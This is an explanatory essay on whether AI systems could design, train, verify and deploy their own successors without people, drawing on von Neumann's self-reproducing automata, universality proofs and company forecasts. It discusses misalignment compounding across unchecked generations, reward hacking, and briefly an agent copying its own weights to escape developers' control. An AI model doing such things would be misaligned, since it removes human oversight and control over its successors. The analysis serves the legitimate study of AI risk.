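# Whether current AI systems could build their own successors without human intervention

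## What the self-improvement loop is and what closing it would mean

The self-improvement loop is the cycle in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps to produce a better AI system, which then takes over the same work. Part of the loop already runs. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that people at AI companies have for years used one generation of language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, to write code for the next. People still choose the aims, judge the results and decide what to release. The loop would close if AI systems could design, train, verify and deploy a successor without human intervention, and that successor could do the same.

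This prospect is usually called recursive self-improvement, but Fortune reports that some companies use the term for any contribution by AI to improving models, and others only for fully autonomous work. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and adds that "we are not there yet". Full closure means that every step of the loop runs, and can run again, without human intervention. Recursive self-improvement means repeated passes through the loop in which each system is also better at producing the next one, so a closed loop whose successors were no better than the systems that built them would not qualify.

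The classic argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Today's question starts from less capable systems than the one Good imagined, since they are very strong at parts of AI research and weaker at others.

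Researchers treat the question as one of catastrophic risk because a closed loop would not need humans to check each generation. Suppose a model is slightly misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. If nobody examines the successor it builds, the successor can inherit the fault. Anthropic describes a future in which the rare misalignment of present models compounds from one successor to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control. Speed makes this worse by leaving people less time to notice a problem and act. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants raised this concern at a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. They also worried that people would understand less of the research. They disagreed widely about how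 likely the extreme scenarios are, but most accepted that they are possible and deserve preparation now.

Catastrophe does not require a closed loop, because people might build a dangerous system entirely by themselves. Salib (2026) concedes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* before arguing that self-improvement is less likely than most accounts assume. Whether AI systems could improve themselves is a separate question from whether they would want to, and it depends on what the work involves.

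### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training program sets the weights by adjusting them over an enormous number of examples. Most of the work of AI development is deciding what that program should do, keeping it running and checking the results.

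Developers first decide what the next model should do better and how much money and computing power to spend on it. They then choose an architecture, the layout of the network. Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer, so developers mostly choose among variations on it. Next, they collect and curate data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists as a separate stage. They gather text and images from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and pay people to label some of what remains.

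Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. Developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, from which it gradually learns general knowledge. A run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has extensive knowledge but is a poor assistant.

Post-training shapes the base model's behaviour and skills. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of the kind of work they want. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Automatic checks matter for the loop because no person has to grade each answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing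 at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs.

Developers alternate between post-training and evaluation until the model meets their specification. An evaluator is whatever scores a candidate: a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. Developers already routinely use models as evaluators. Toner and colleagues describe companies using them at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions.

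After that, someone decides whether to release the model. Engineers build ordinary software around it, connect it to tools and serve it to users from data centres, where they watch for faults and issue updates. A model may be released only within the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment matters most here, because a model available only to the company's staff can already work on the next one.

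### The five conditions of full closure

Four verbs cover all these stages, and the demand on an unaided system is different for each.

Design includes the goal, the architecture, the data and the experiments that inform them. The system would have to choose its own targets, decide which experiments deserve scarce computing time, interpret the results and abandon ideas that fail. People call this research judgement. A person who picks the direction in every cycle is intervening. A single instruction at the outset, such as "build a better model", is best not counted as intervention, since counting it would rule out every loop that people start.

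Training a model involves writing code, but much of the work is operations. Someone has to start the run on a cluster of machines and monitor it for weeks, and when a chip fails or the model stops learning, they have to find the cause and resume the run. A system working without human help would have to do all of this and also find or generate the data and rewards that people now help to supply.

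To verify a successor, the system must establish that the new model is better than the old one and fit to replace it. A fixed set of tests is easy to run, but it stops being informative once models score close to full marks. Somebody must then write harder tests, and somebody must also catch reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. If people have to do either job in each generation, the system does not meet this condition.

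Deploying a successor requires technical setup and permission. Within the loop, the setup is modest, since the successor needs the computing power, tools and access rights that its predecessor had. Companies deliberately leave the permission to people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for a new model, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes an additional, earlier check that would require structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

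A rule requiring human approval is poor evidence of what AI systems can do. A company might keep a person in charge of a decision that software could make just as well, or remove the person even though the software decides badly. Whether AI systems could build their own successors depends on whether the work would get done, and done well enough for another cycle, if no person acted. The loop can still count as closed if a supervisor watches a run and never needs to stop it, but not if an engineer has to rescue a stalled run.

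The fifth condition is that the successor can run the loop again. Plenty of impressive automation would fail it. In distillation, for example, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". An AI system that distilled itself into a smaller model would produce a new model quickly and cheaply. But because the method needs a stronger teacher, it cannot directly advance the state of the art, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. The student might well be too weak to carry out the next round.

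*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, applies a stricter standard for recursive improvement. A gain must increase the system's capacity to produce further gains, so repeated optimisation alone is not enough. The survey finds that some systems keep useful changes and that a few, in restricted settings, get better at producing the next change. It finds none that yet shows unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

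One complete pass without help would therefore demonstrate only the first four conditions, for one system on one occasion. Testing the fifth would require at least a second pass, run by the successor, and small errors might take several generations to show. The loop can also be partly closed, and researchers have proposed scales for grading how far, but full closure means meeting all five conditions.

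### What counts as the system

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. The question is practical because people use "AI system" to mean at least three different things.

The narrowest system is the bare model, meaning the weights and the code that runs them. It receives an input, computes an output and stops. It might write every program that a training run needs, but it cannot launch one, and it keeps no record of its earlier work. Because a bare model cannot act, it cannot close the loop, however capable it is.

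An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. The ordinary program around the model, called a scaffold, gives it those tools, memory and instructions. The model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. An agent can run experiments and train small models. It can also rewrite its own scaffold, in which case the successor is a new agent with the same weights. That loop needs few resources and can repeat quickly, so an agent might close it long before it could produce a new frontier model, which would require keeping a project on course for months. Whether an agent can build its successor may therefore depend on whether "successor" means a new agent with the same weights or a new frontier model.

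"An AI system" could also mean a laboratory's whole fleet of agents, working in parallel with shared records and a large supply of chips. Anthropic says that its agents already delegate hours of work to other agents, and it pictures a future "virtual lab" that AI systems run while people oversee and validate. It also describes an early, small-scale case from April 2026, in which a group of agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, proposed and tested their own hypotheses, and shared their findings with one another. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

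A fleet of agents can divide up a project too long for any one agent, and some of its members can check the work of others. The case that the loop can be closed is strongest for fleets, and a test of a single agent may understate what a fleet can do. Observers can just as easily overstate it, because a laboratory's output also depends on the people who set up the cluster, assign the tasks and fix what breaks. Crediting all of that output to the agents assumes that they could have produced it without those people.

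### Software closure and industrial closure

Even a fleet that met all five conditions would depend on things it did not make. Toner and colleagues note that an organisation doing AI research also needs people to raise money, hire staff, buy or rent computing hardware and maintain it. Whether these jobs are part of the loop depends on how broadly the loop is defined.

In a closed software loop, AI systems do everything from design to deployment, while people still supply the chips, electricity, buildings and money. These supplies count as background conditions as long as the suppliers make no decisions about the successor itself. A technician who replaces a burnt-out chip is a borderline case because the run may stop without the repair, but the technician makes no research decisions and so fits better on the supply side. In a closed industrial loop, AI systems and the machines they direct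 would also build and power the data centres, make the chips and obtain the raw materials.

The distinction matters for risk because a closed software loop would be enough to make human checks on each generation unnecessary, even without robot factories. People would still have some control over the process and its pace because they could withhold power, hardware or funds, but industrial closure would weaken that control. Anthropic expects progress in a software loop to depend on the available computing power and how quickly the systems found more efficient methods, and it names chip fabrication and the expansion of electricity grids as possible limits.

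The industrial version is also much further away. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that general-purpose AI systems could not yet work with robotic components to do basic physical tasks such as housework, which are far simpler than running a chip plant. Most of the current dispute is therefore about software. The industrial version has the longer theoretical history, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann's design for an automaton that builds a copy of itself from a supply of parts.

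## The difference between computing anything and building anything

Von Neumann's design grew out of the mathematician Alan Turing's 1936 proof that a single machine could carry out every computation that any machine can. Von Neumann asked whether a single machine could also build every machine, including itself. The two abilities are easy to confuse when the product is software, because producing a new model is a computation and a language model can in principle compute anything. But this is equally true of models that cannot write a sentence, so it gives no reason to think that today's systems could build their successors.

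### Turing universality

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with an endless tape of cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules determines what the head writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists generally accept, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a computer can.

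A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine and its input. A system is Turing universal if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough memory and time. Researchers can prove that a system is universal by showing that it can simulate a machine already known to be universal. One such machine, U15,2, which Turlough Neary and Damien Woods described in 2009, has only 15 states and two symbols. Researchers have used it in three successive proofs about language models.

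The obstacle for a language model is memory, because it can read only a limited amount of text at a time, its context window. If it also always gives the same answer to the same input, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, got round this limit by connecting a Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory. A short program fetched a prompt from the memory, gave it to the model, searched the answer for values to store, and repeated the cycle. Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each of the 15 states of the universal Turing machine U15,2. The model could receive only a finite set of prompts, so he could check its answer to every one. If each step is right, the whole simulation is right, however long it runs. He also kept the surrounding program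 too simple to be universal by itself.

That program still did some of the computation, and Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed it by using the model's own output as its memory. The model reads a small window at the start of a long string of symbols and adds its answer to the end, then the window moves along one symbol. This procedure matches a Lag system, a kind of rewriting system from 1963. Each rule in a Lag system matches the first symbols of a string, adds one or more symbols to the end and deletes the first. If each rule adds the symbol it deletes, the string "abc" becomes "bca" and then "cab", so the window eventually reaches every part of the memory. Some rules must add two symbols, because otherwise the memory could never grow.

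Schuurmans and colleagues translated U15,2 into 2,027 such rules, each of which depends on two symbols. They then found a single system prompt, an instruction placed before each input, that made Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 apply all 2,027 rules correctly. The model always had to choose its most probable output, so that its behaviour never varied. Under those conditions, it could run any program with no change to its weights.

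In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (January 2026) reduced the list to 1,857 rules and showed that a Llama 4 model from Meta could execute them all. They then repeated the exercise with untrained networks, whose weights were still random. Such a network cannot follow instructions in English, so they trained a codebook, a pair of separate networks that translate the symbols of the Lag system into inputs for the random network and translate its outputs back. They left the random network's weights unchanged. For random networks above a minimum size, which depended on the architecture, they found codebooks that let the network execute every rule.

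The trained codebook only translates symbols one at a time, so the random network still has to turn each pair of symbols into the right answer. Training the codebook amounts to searching for an encoding in which the network happens to do this. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a language model's computational power easier to direct, rather than creating that power. They call this ease "programmability".

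### Universality without competence

If a random network and a frontier model are both universal, universality cannot explain why one can do things the other cannot. The Turing machine U15,2 is also universal, with only 15 states, and nobody expects it to do AI research. Universality therefore doesn't help determine whether a model can design an experiment, fix a failing training run or evaluate a successor.

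Lewandowski and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that because language models are universal, the failures other researchers have reported in planning, logical reasoning and self-correction do not come from inherent computational limits. In their view, every behaviour a computer could produce has some prompt that would elicit it, but that prompt may be long, unstructured and very hard to find. For the self-improvement loop, the difficulty is finding it. A prompt that made a weak model output a better successor might have to contain the successor's design, in which case whoever wrote the prompt would have done the research. In all three proofs, people supplied the program and the language model only executed it.

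The definition also allows unlimited memory and time. Each pass through the Llama model uses about 17 billion weights, so applying one rule takes tens of billions of arithmetic operations and adds one or two symbols to a string. A universal model could in principle simulate the training of its successor this way, but no data centre could finish the job. In practice, agents write a training program and run it on ordinary chips, and the quality of that program depends on their skill.

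Finally, a computation only turns symbols into other symbols, and something else has to act on the result. This is the gap between computing and building that interested von Neumann.

### Von Neumann's five questions

Von Neumann began a long manuscript on the subject in 1952 and left it unfinished at his death in 1957. Arthur Burks edited and completed it. In the resulting book, von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, posed five questions about automata, by which he meant both artificial machines and living things:

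- Logical universality: can an automaton carry out every logical operation that finite means allow?
- Constructibility: can one automaton build another from suitable raw materials?
- Construction-universality: can a single automaton build every other automaton?
- Self-reproduction: can an automaton build another exactly like itself?
- Evolution: can automata build more complicated automata, or more efficient ones, over successive generations?

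Turing had in effect answered the question about logical universality. The question about evolution is the closest to recursive self-improvement, and its answer does not follow from the others, because an automaton might be able to compute anything without being able to build anything, or might copy itself forever without improving.

Constructive universality is a system's ability to build any system of a given class, including itself, from a description and a supply of parts. It does not require Turing universality, because a universal constructor need not contain a universal computer, as von Neumann pointed out and Pesavento (1995) notes in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. The constructor has to read a description, carry out the building steps and start the finished product.

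Sayama's *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* identifies two further differences. A universal computer can imitate every other computer, whereas a constructor is universal only relative to a stated set of products. A computer can also be separate from the symbols it handles, but a constructor that builds itself must be made of the same parts it handles and obey the same physical rules. It is therefore not obvious that a constructor can build itself, and anyone who claims it can has to show this.

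### How an automaton can build itself

A machine that builds itself from a description seems to face an endless regress. The description must cover the whole machine, including the description, so it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on. Von Neumann avoided the regress by using the description in two different ways.

He first imagined the automaton floating in a container with an unlimited supply of simple parts, which it could pick up and join together. It has three working components and a tape:

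- A, the constructor, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts.
- B, the copier, duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- C, the controller, tells A and B when to act and releases the finished product.
- φ, the description, is a passive tape. The tape φ(X) contains the instructions for building a machine X.

Suppose the tape describes the three working components, so that it is φ(A+B+C). The controller gives the tape to the constructor, which builds a new A+B+C. This offspring has no tape yet, so it could not reproduce. The controller then gives the tape to the copier, which makes a duplicate. The controller attaches the duplicate to the offspring, separates the offspring from its parent and starts it. There are now two complete automata, each consisting of A+B+C and φ(A+B+C), and either can repeat the process.

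The regress disappears because φ describes only A, B and C. B can copy the tape itself without a description. The automaton works from a description instead of examining its own body because probing a running machine changes it, while a passive tape stays unchanged as B copies it.

Von Neumann's scheme also allows an extra component, D, which plays no part in reproduction. If the tape is φ(A+B+C+D), the offspring inherits D along with everything else. An accidental change to the description of A, B or C will usually produce offspring that cannot reproduce, but a change to the description of D can give the offspring a new ability, which it passes on. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, von Neumann wanted a universal constructor because he sought machines that could perform arbitrary useful tasks as well as reproduce, and whose tasks could grow more complex as the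 machines evolved.

Von Neumann moved the design of his self-reproducing machine from floating parts to a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules. Pesavento and his collaborator R. Nobili built the first working version in 1994, as a computer simulation with slightly extended rules. Their machine also both copies and decodes its tape. The design was limited as a model of life because a single error could break it, but it showed that a machine can, in principle, build a complete equal of itself, given parts, a suitable environment and the right description.

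### The critical size

Von Neumann wanted to explain why organisms can produce offspring as complicated as themselves, while a factory is normally more complicated than anything it makes. Over long periods, evolution has even produced more complicated organisms. If machines could only build machines simpler than themselves, any line of successors would soon end.

He suspected that a threshold separated the two cases. In his words, "there is a minimum number of parts below which complication is degenerative", meaning that offspring are simpler than their parents. Above this threshold, automata can build others at least as complicated as themselves, and the process can become "explosive" if someone arranges it properly. By complication he meant what a system can do, not how many parts it has. He never defined the term exactly or calculated the threshold, though he was convinced that it had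 to do with self-reproduction.

An AI system that can only distil itself into a weaker student is below von Neumann's threshold. Crossing the threshold would not guarantee improvement, because he claimed only that growth becomes possible beyond it. His automaton copies itself exactly and never gets better unless something changes its tape.

Self-reproduction alone does not show great constructive power either, because a system can be very good at copying itself yet unable to build anything better. The computer scientist Christopher Langton later designed small loops in a cellular automaton that copy themselves but cannot build arbitrary machines. Pesavento observes that this work showed self-reproduction does not have to be a special case of universal construction.

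The physicist David Deutsch has extended von Neumann's idea from cellular automata to physics as a whole. *Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) defines a constructor as anything that can cause a transformation without losing its ability to cause it again. Deutsch reasons that a machine whose battery dies after a hundred runs was never a constructor for its task, because the hundredth run left it unable to continue. The same machine might qualify if charged batteries counted among its supplies. *Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026) describes a universal constructor as a programmable machine that could perform every physically possible task. No AI system is close to that, but Deutsch's definition gives a strict test for the narrower task of building AI models. A pipeline that needs an engineer after every tenth model does not keep its ability to produce models, while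 one that needs only electricity and replacement chips might.

### A training pipeline in von Neumann's terms

A company's training pipeline has recognisable counterparts to all of von Neumann's components.

| Von Neumann's automaton | What it does | Counterpart in a training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Constructor A | Builds a product from a description | The training stack: the software that prepares data, trains a model and saves its weights |
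| Copier B | Duplicates the description without interpreting it | An ordinary file copy |
| Controller C | Coordinates the other two and starts the offspring | An orchestrating agent that launches jobs and hands over to the new model |
| Description φ | Specifies the whole machine | The recipe: code, settings, training data and tests |
| Parts and environment | Supply material, energy and physical laws | Chips, storage and electricity |

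In one cycle, the orchestrating agent would pass the recipe to the training stack, which would prepare the data, pretrain and post-train a model, and save the new weights. The agent would then copy the recipe to a new directory without needing to interpret it. Finally, it would load the new weights into a fresh scaffold, give the resulting agent the copied recipe and the necessary access rights, and start it. The new agent could then run the next cycle.

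The recipe contains the code and data from which training produces the weights, so it can leave out the weights themselves, just as φ contains instructions for building A and not A itself. It must also include the code of the training stack and of the agent's scaffold. That code is used both as text in the recipe and as a running program, and von Neumann's design depends on the same dual use.

The comparison is imperfect. Von Neumann's automaton makes an exact copy of itself, whereas training usually begins from random weights, so two runs of the same recipe produce different models. They can be equal only in performance, which someone or something has to measure. The written recipe may also be incomplete. If post-training relies on people to rate answers, or if the cluster works only because an engineer remembers how to configure it, copying the files will miss the part of the recipe that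 is in people's heads. The pipeline also builds files, not chips. Its software therefore meets Sayama's requirement that a constructor consist of the parts it handles, but its hardware does not, which is the difference between software closure and industrial closure.

Three achievements can sound alike but are quite different. One is copying weights. An agent with access to its own weights can duplicate them and start the duplicate on another machine. This can be dangerous, because the copy may escape its developers' control, but it uses only B and C. Copying doesn't train a new model, and the copy is exactly as capable as the original.

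It is much harder for an agent to follow a training recipe and build a model as capable as itself. The agent must operate the training stack, recover from failures, check the result and hand over a recipe that the new model can use in turn. Success over several generations would show that AI systems can repeatedly train and deploy successors without people. It would show little about whether they can design them, since each agent could follow the same recipe.

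To build something better, the agent must change the recipe and know that the change helped. Von Neumann's constructor doesn't help with this, because it builds whatever the tape describes, good or bad. A training stack likewise runs whatever recipe it is given. This universality is almost trivial for software, since a model is a file and a computer with enough storage can write any file. Today's computers could write the weights of a far better model if anyone knew what those weights were.

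A universal constructor still needs the right description, just as a universal computer needs the right program. In a software loop, much of the difference between computing and building is a matter of tools, permission and chips, which a company can provide. But a better recipe has to be found through research, so whether current systems could build their own successors depends mostly on how well they can do that research.

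### Does self-improvement require introspection?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that theory sets a further condition, a version of von Neumann's critical size for self-improving AI. They propose that a system can keep modifying itself only if it can introspect, which they define as simulating its own operations well enough to evaluate and change them. Below this threshold, they say, errors build up and improvement stalls. Their definition does not involve consciousness.

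The argument starts from Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation. Let f be any procedure that takes a program's source code, always finishes, and returns a program's source code. The theorem guarantees that some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. In effect, e can act on its own source code as if someone had given it a copy.

The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own source code. A quine typically contains a template stored as data and instructions that use the template twice, once to print the instructions and once to print the data. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is a software version of von Neumann's method, which also used one description in two ways.

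They then choose a more ambitious f with three stages. The first, f_T, simulates a program for at most T steps. An evaluation function V then scores the result, and a modification function M rewrites the source code to improve the score, so f = M ∘ V ∘ f_T, applied from right to left. The limit of T steps is needed because a simulation without one might never finish, and the theorem applies only to procedures that always do. Kleene's theorem yields a program that simulates itself, scores its own behaviour and outputs a revised version. Running the revised version produces another, and so on.

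Zhang and colleagues prove two results about such programs. First, a finite series of modifications can turn a program of this form into any source code. Second, a self-contained program that can deliberately modify every part of itself must include a description from which its whole body can be generated, and an interpreter that can use that description. The introspection threshold itself is a conjecture, and they say that even a system above it might not improve. Whether it does depends on the quality of V and M, and no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement.

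Kleene's theorem shows that introspective programs exist, but not whether any language model is one. On that question, Zhang and colleagues cite experiments with mixed results. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict the first model's behaviour, which suggests that the first had some private access to its own workings. Song and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models and found no such advantage when the models judged their own grammatical knowledge. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable self-knowledge.

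They also see a structural problem. A bare model cannot change its own weights or read them, since they are far too large to fit in its context window. An agent can rewrite its scaffold, but they count this as only partial self-modification because the model inside stays the same. They compare today's systems to a von Neumann automaton that lacks its own blueprint.

The natural reply is that the blueprint is the training recipe, meaning the code, data and settings. To build a better successor, an agent can edit the recipe, train a small model, measure the result and keep the change if it helps. It does not need to read its weights or simulate itself, and von Neumann's automaton did not simulate itself either. Human developers improve models the same way. They cannot tell from a frontier model's weights how it does most of what it does, yet for years they have produced better models by changing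 recipes and running tests.

Zhang and colleagues allow for this reply by conceding that the description a system needs "need not be a literal, uncompressed copy of every weight". Their theorem requires a description that can generate the system, and a complete training recipe is one. If a recipe counts, an agent inside an AI company could meet the requirement once the company let it read and edit the recipe. An agent outside the company usually could not, because developers of leading models do not publish their full training data and code.

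Part of their argument is sound. A system that cannot predict the effect of a change has to try it, and trials are expensive. A developer can test most ideas only on small models and must judge which results will hold at full scale. An agent that understood its own workings might waste fewer experiments. The demand for a complete description also has merit, because a self-improvement loop cannot pass on or improve anything that its recipe leaves out, such as an evaluation that only people know how to perform. These points suggest that introspection would make self-improvement more efficient, or that an incomplete recipe would limit it, but they do not show that a system must simulate itself before it can produce a better successor.

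The theorem also concerns systems that can deliberately modify every part of themselves, which is a stronger ability than the loop needs. A loop might leave some part unchanged, such as the network's basic architecture, and still produce better models for many generations.

### Constructive universality for language models

Agent researchers have borrowed two ideas from von Neumann. Schuurmans's 2023 proof follows his 1945 design for a computer that stores its program in memory, with a language model acting as the processor. Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton has had less influence. Besides the work of Zhang and his co-authors, the main attempt to apply it to AI agents is Wanpeng Xie's September 2026 paper, *Dalek*. *Dalek* describes a working software machine with a constructor, a copier, a controller and a written description of the whole. In place of von Neumann's extra component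 D, it has a language model that writes new parts and a compiler that tests them. Parts that pass can be added to the description, and the machine's offspring inherit them.

Xie criticizes the introspection argument for addressing only the language model. In Dalek, the model is one replaceable part, and the machine around it reproduces. Xie also requires every mechanism a claim depends on to be either part of the machine or on a declared list of things the host provides. In a company, that rule would prevent people from crediting agents with work that engineers quietly do for them.

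In one test, the experimenter removed Dalek's controller, which left the machine unable to reproduce, and then sent a specification of what the missing part should do. The language model wrote a new controller, the compiler tested it, and the machine installed it. The machine then produced an offspring, which produced one of its own. All three generations carried the same 2,112-character controller, and the first two used it to reproduce. The run took about four minutes.

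This shows that an agent can repair its means of reproduction and pass the repair on. It does not show improvement, since the new controller restored an old ability. It was also a single run, and Xie acknowledges that people supplied the goals, the specification and the standard of success. Most importantly for the loop, the language model was an outside service whose weights never changed, so the offspring were new agents with the same model, which is the easier kind of successor. As future work, Xie suggests opening up the model too, with the training data and process as its description and the weights as the product, as in the table above. Nobody has yet reported doing this for a frontier model.

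There is no standard statement of constructive universality for language models, and no proof comparable to those for Turing universality. A statement would have to specify which models the system can build, what supplies it receives and how much help people may give. A proof would then have to show that the system itself is among the things it can build. The computational proofs were possible because they only required checking a model on a finite set of 1,857 or 2,027 rules, which cover every case it will meet. A training pipeline can't be checked this way, because chips fail in new ways, data run out and tests stop being informative. Evidence that a pipeline can build its successor therefore has to come from actual attempts.

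## Three positions on whether current systems could close the loop

No company has reported trying to have a frontier model build its successor without human intervention, so people have to argue from partial evidence. Even those who expect the loop to close soon mostly think it will take better models than today's, so the dispute is about what today's systems lack.

On the sufficiency view, current AI systems lack nothing fundamental, and present methods will close the loop after more rounds of ordinary improvement. On the bottleneck view, AI systems will do most of the labour, but people will still have to set the direction, judge the results and decide what to scale up or release. On the missing-ingredient view, language models lack something that more training of the same kind cannot provide. Some people hold parts of more than one view.

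### The sufficiency view

The case that current systems could close the loop starts from how AI research usually advances. Ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, such as the transformer and the mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of a network process each input. Anthropic describes most of the work in between as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Agents already do much of this well. If most progress comes from this work, a system that masters it could make most of the progress without having an idea as good as the transformer.

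Jack Clark makes the argument at greater length in *Import AI 455* (2026). He co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote its essay, so the two sources are not independent. He thinks AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering. He is less sure about research, but he points out that a lot of it consists of rerunning existing experiments with different settings, which software can also choose. He concludes that even fairly uncreative systems could improve themselves, though more slowly than inventive ones.

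Research judgement is the obvious gap, and Anthropic says that its models still fall well short of people at choosing goals. It has two replies. The cautious one is that progress would speed up even if models never acquired good judgement, because people would spend most of their time setting directions while agents did the rest, so each researcher would steer far more work. This is a good argument that progress would accelerate, but not that the loop would close, since a person would still pick the direction in every cycle.

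The bolder reply is that models may eventually acquire judgement, just as they learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles. Anthropic sees early signs of this in tests where newer models proposed better next steps for research sessions that had gone off course. One weakness of the comparison with jokes is that anyone can check the explanation of a joke at once, while a research direction may take months and a lot of computing power to prove right or wrong. A model therefore gets far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes about research directions.

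On the sufficiency view, closing the loop is a matter of degree. People at Anthropic first wrote all the code themselves, then copied snippets from chatbots, then handed whole files to agents, and now delegate hours of work at a time. None of these steps required a new kind of machine, and on this view the remaining steps won't either.

Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement "not inevitable" and describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because good judgement requires a new architecture rather than more computing power and data. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because no capability it can measure has yet levelled off. But it thinks the evidence points toward the second future, so what it expects in the near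 term is close to the bottleneck view.

### Forecasts of closure

In May 2026, Clark put the chance of automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at about 60%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported this as the chance of a model "fully training its successor". Clark's claim is slightly weaker. He defines the milestone as a frontier model being able to train a successor autonomously, and elsewhere as a system that "could plausibly" build one, so a company could reach it without ever letting the model try.

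He did not expect this in 2026 and gave it a 30% chance for 2027, because he thought AI research needs some creativity that models had not yet shown in a major way. He did expect a demonstration with a smaller, non-frontier model within a year or two. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2028, he thinks this will have revealed "some fundamental deficiency" in the current approach, which human invention would have to overcome. That outcome would support the missing-ingredient view.

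Some forecasts from November 2026, which followed a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, have shorter timelines. The report was by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a "naive extrapolation" could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data on automation. Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Salvaggio quotes, predicted AI as good as the best humans at AI research within "a couple of months".

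These forecasts are about different events. A system could match the best human researchers and still work under their direction, and nearly full automation would still leave some of the work to humans. Todd also assumes that the last tasks will be automated at about the same rate as the earlier ones, which people who hold the bottleneck view deny.

### The bottleneck view

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI wants that system to work under human supervision too, so the goal is not a forecast of full closure. OpenAI says people currently choose what to research, pick out the ideas and results worth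 following up, and decide on scaling, pausing and deployment.

Its sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), looked at where agents still perform unevenly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company as saying "humans are still central to AI development".

OpenAI is describing the present, so its description is compatible with the sufficiency view. The bottleneck view also requires a reason to think that people will stay necessary. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, offers one. He expects that people will be able to hand AI any task they understand well enough to specify, but will still have to do the work between tasks, which is essential and hard to formalise. An example might be noticing that two teams have based their experiments on the same mistaken assumption, when nobody had been assigned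 to check. On this account, a company would still need people even if AI could perform every task on its list.

Narayanan's precedent is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code and still need engineers. His own research found limits in current agents' creativity and judgement, but because developers might soon overcome these limits, he does not base his argument on them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise calls its findings tentative.

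The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), accepts that models will become central to AI development but expects friction to keep their improvements from compounding. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a frontier model has to be good at many things at once, and a change that helps with one can harm another. In Lambert's view, the best researchers are the ones who can make many separate ideas work together, which is a different skill from improving one number. He also expects additional agents to produce more and more repetition, so that progress is closer to linear than exponential.

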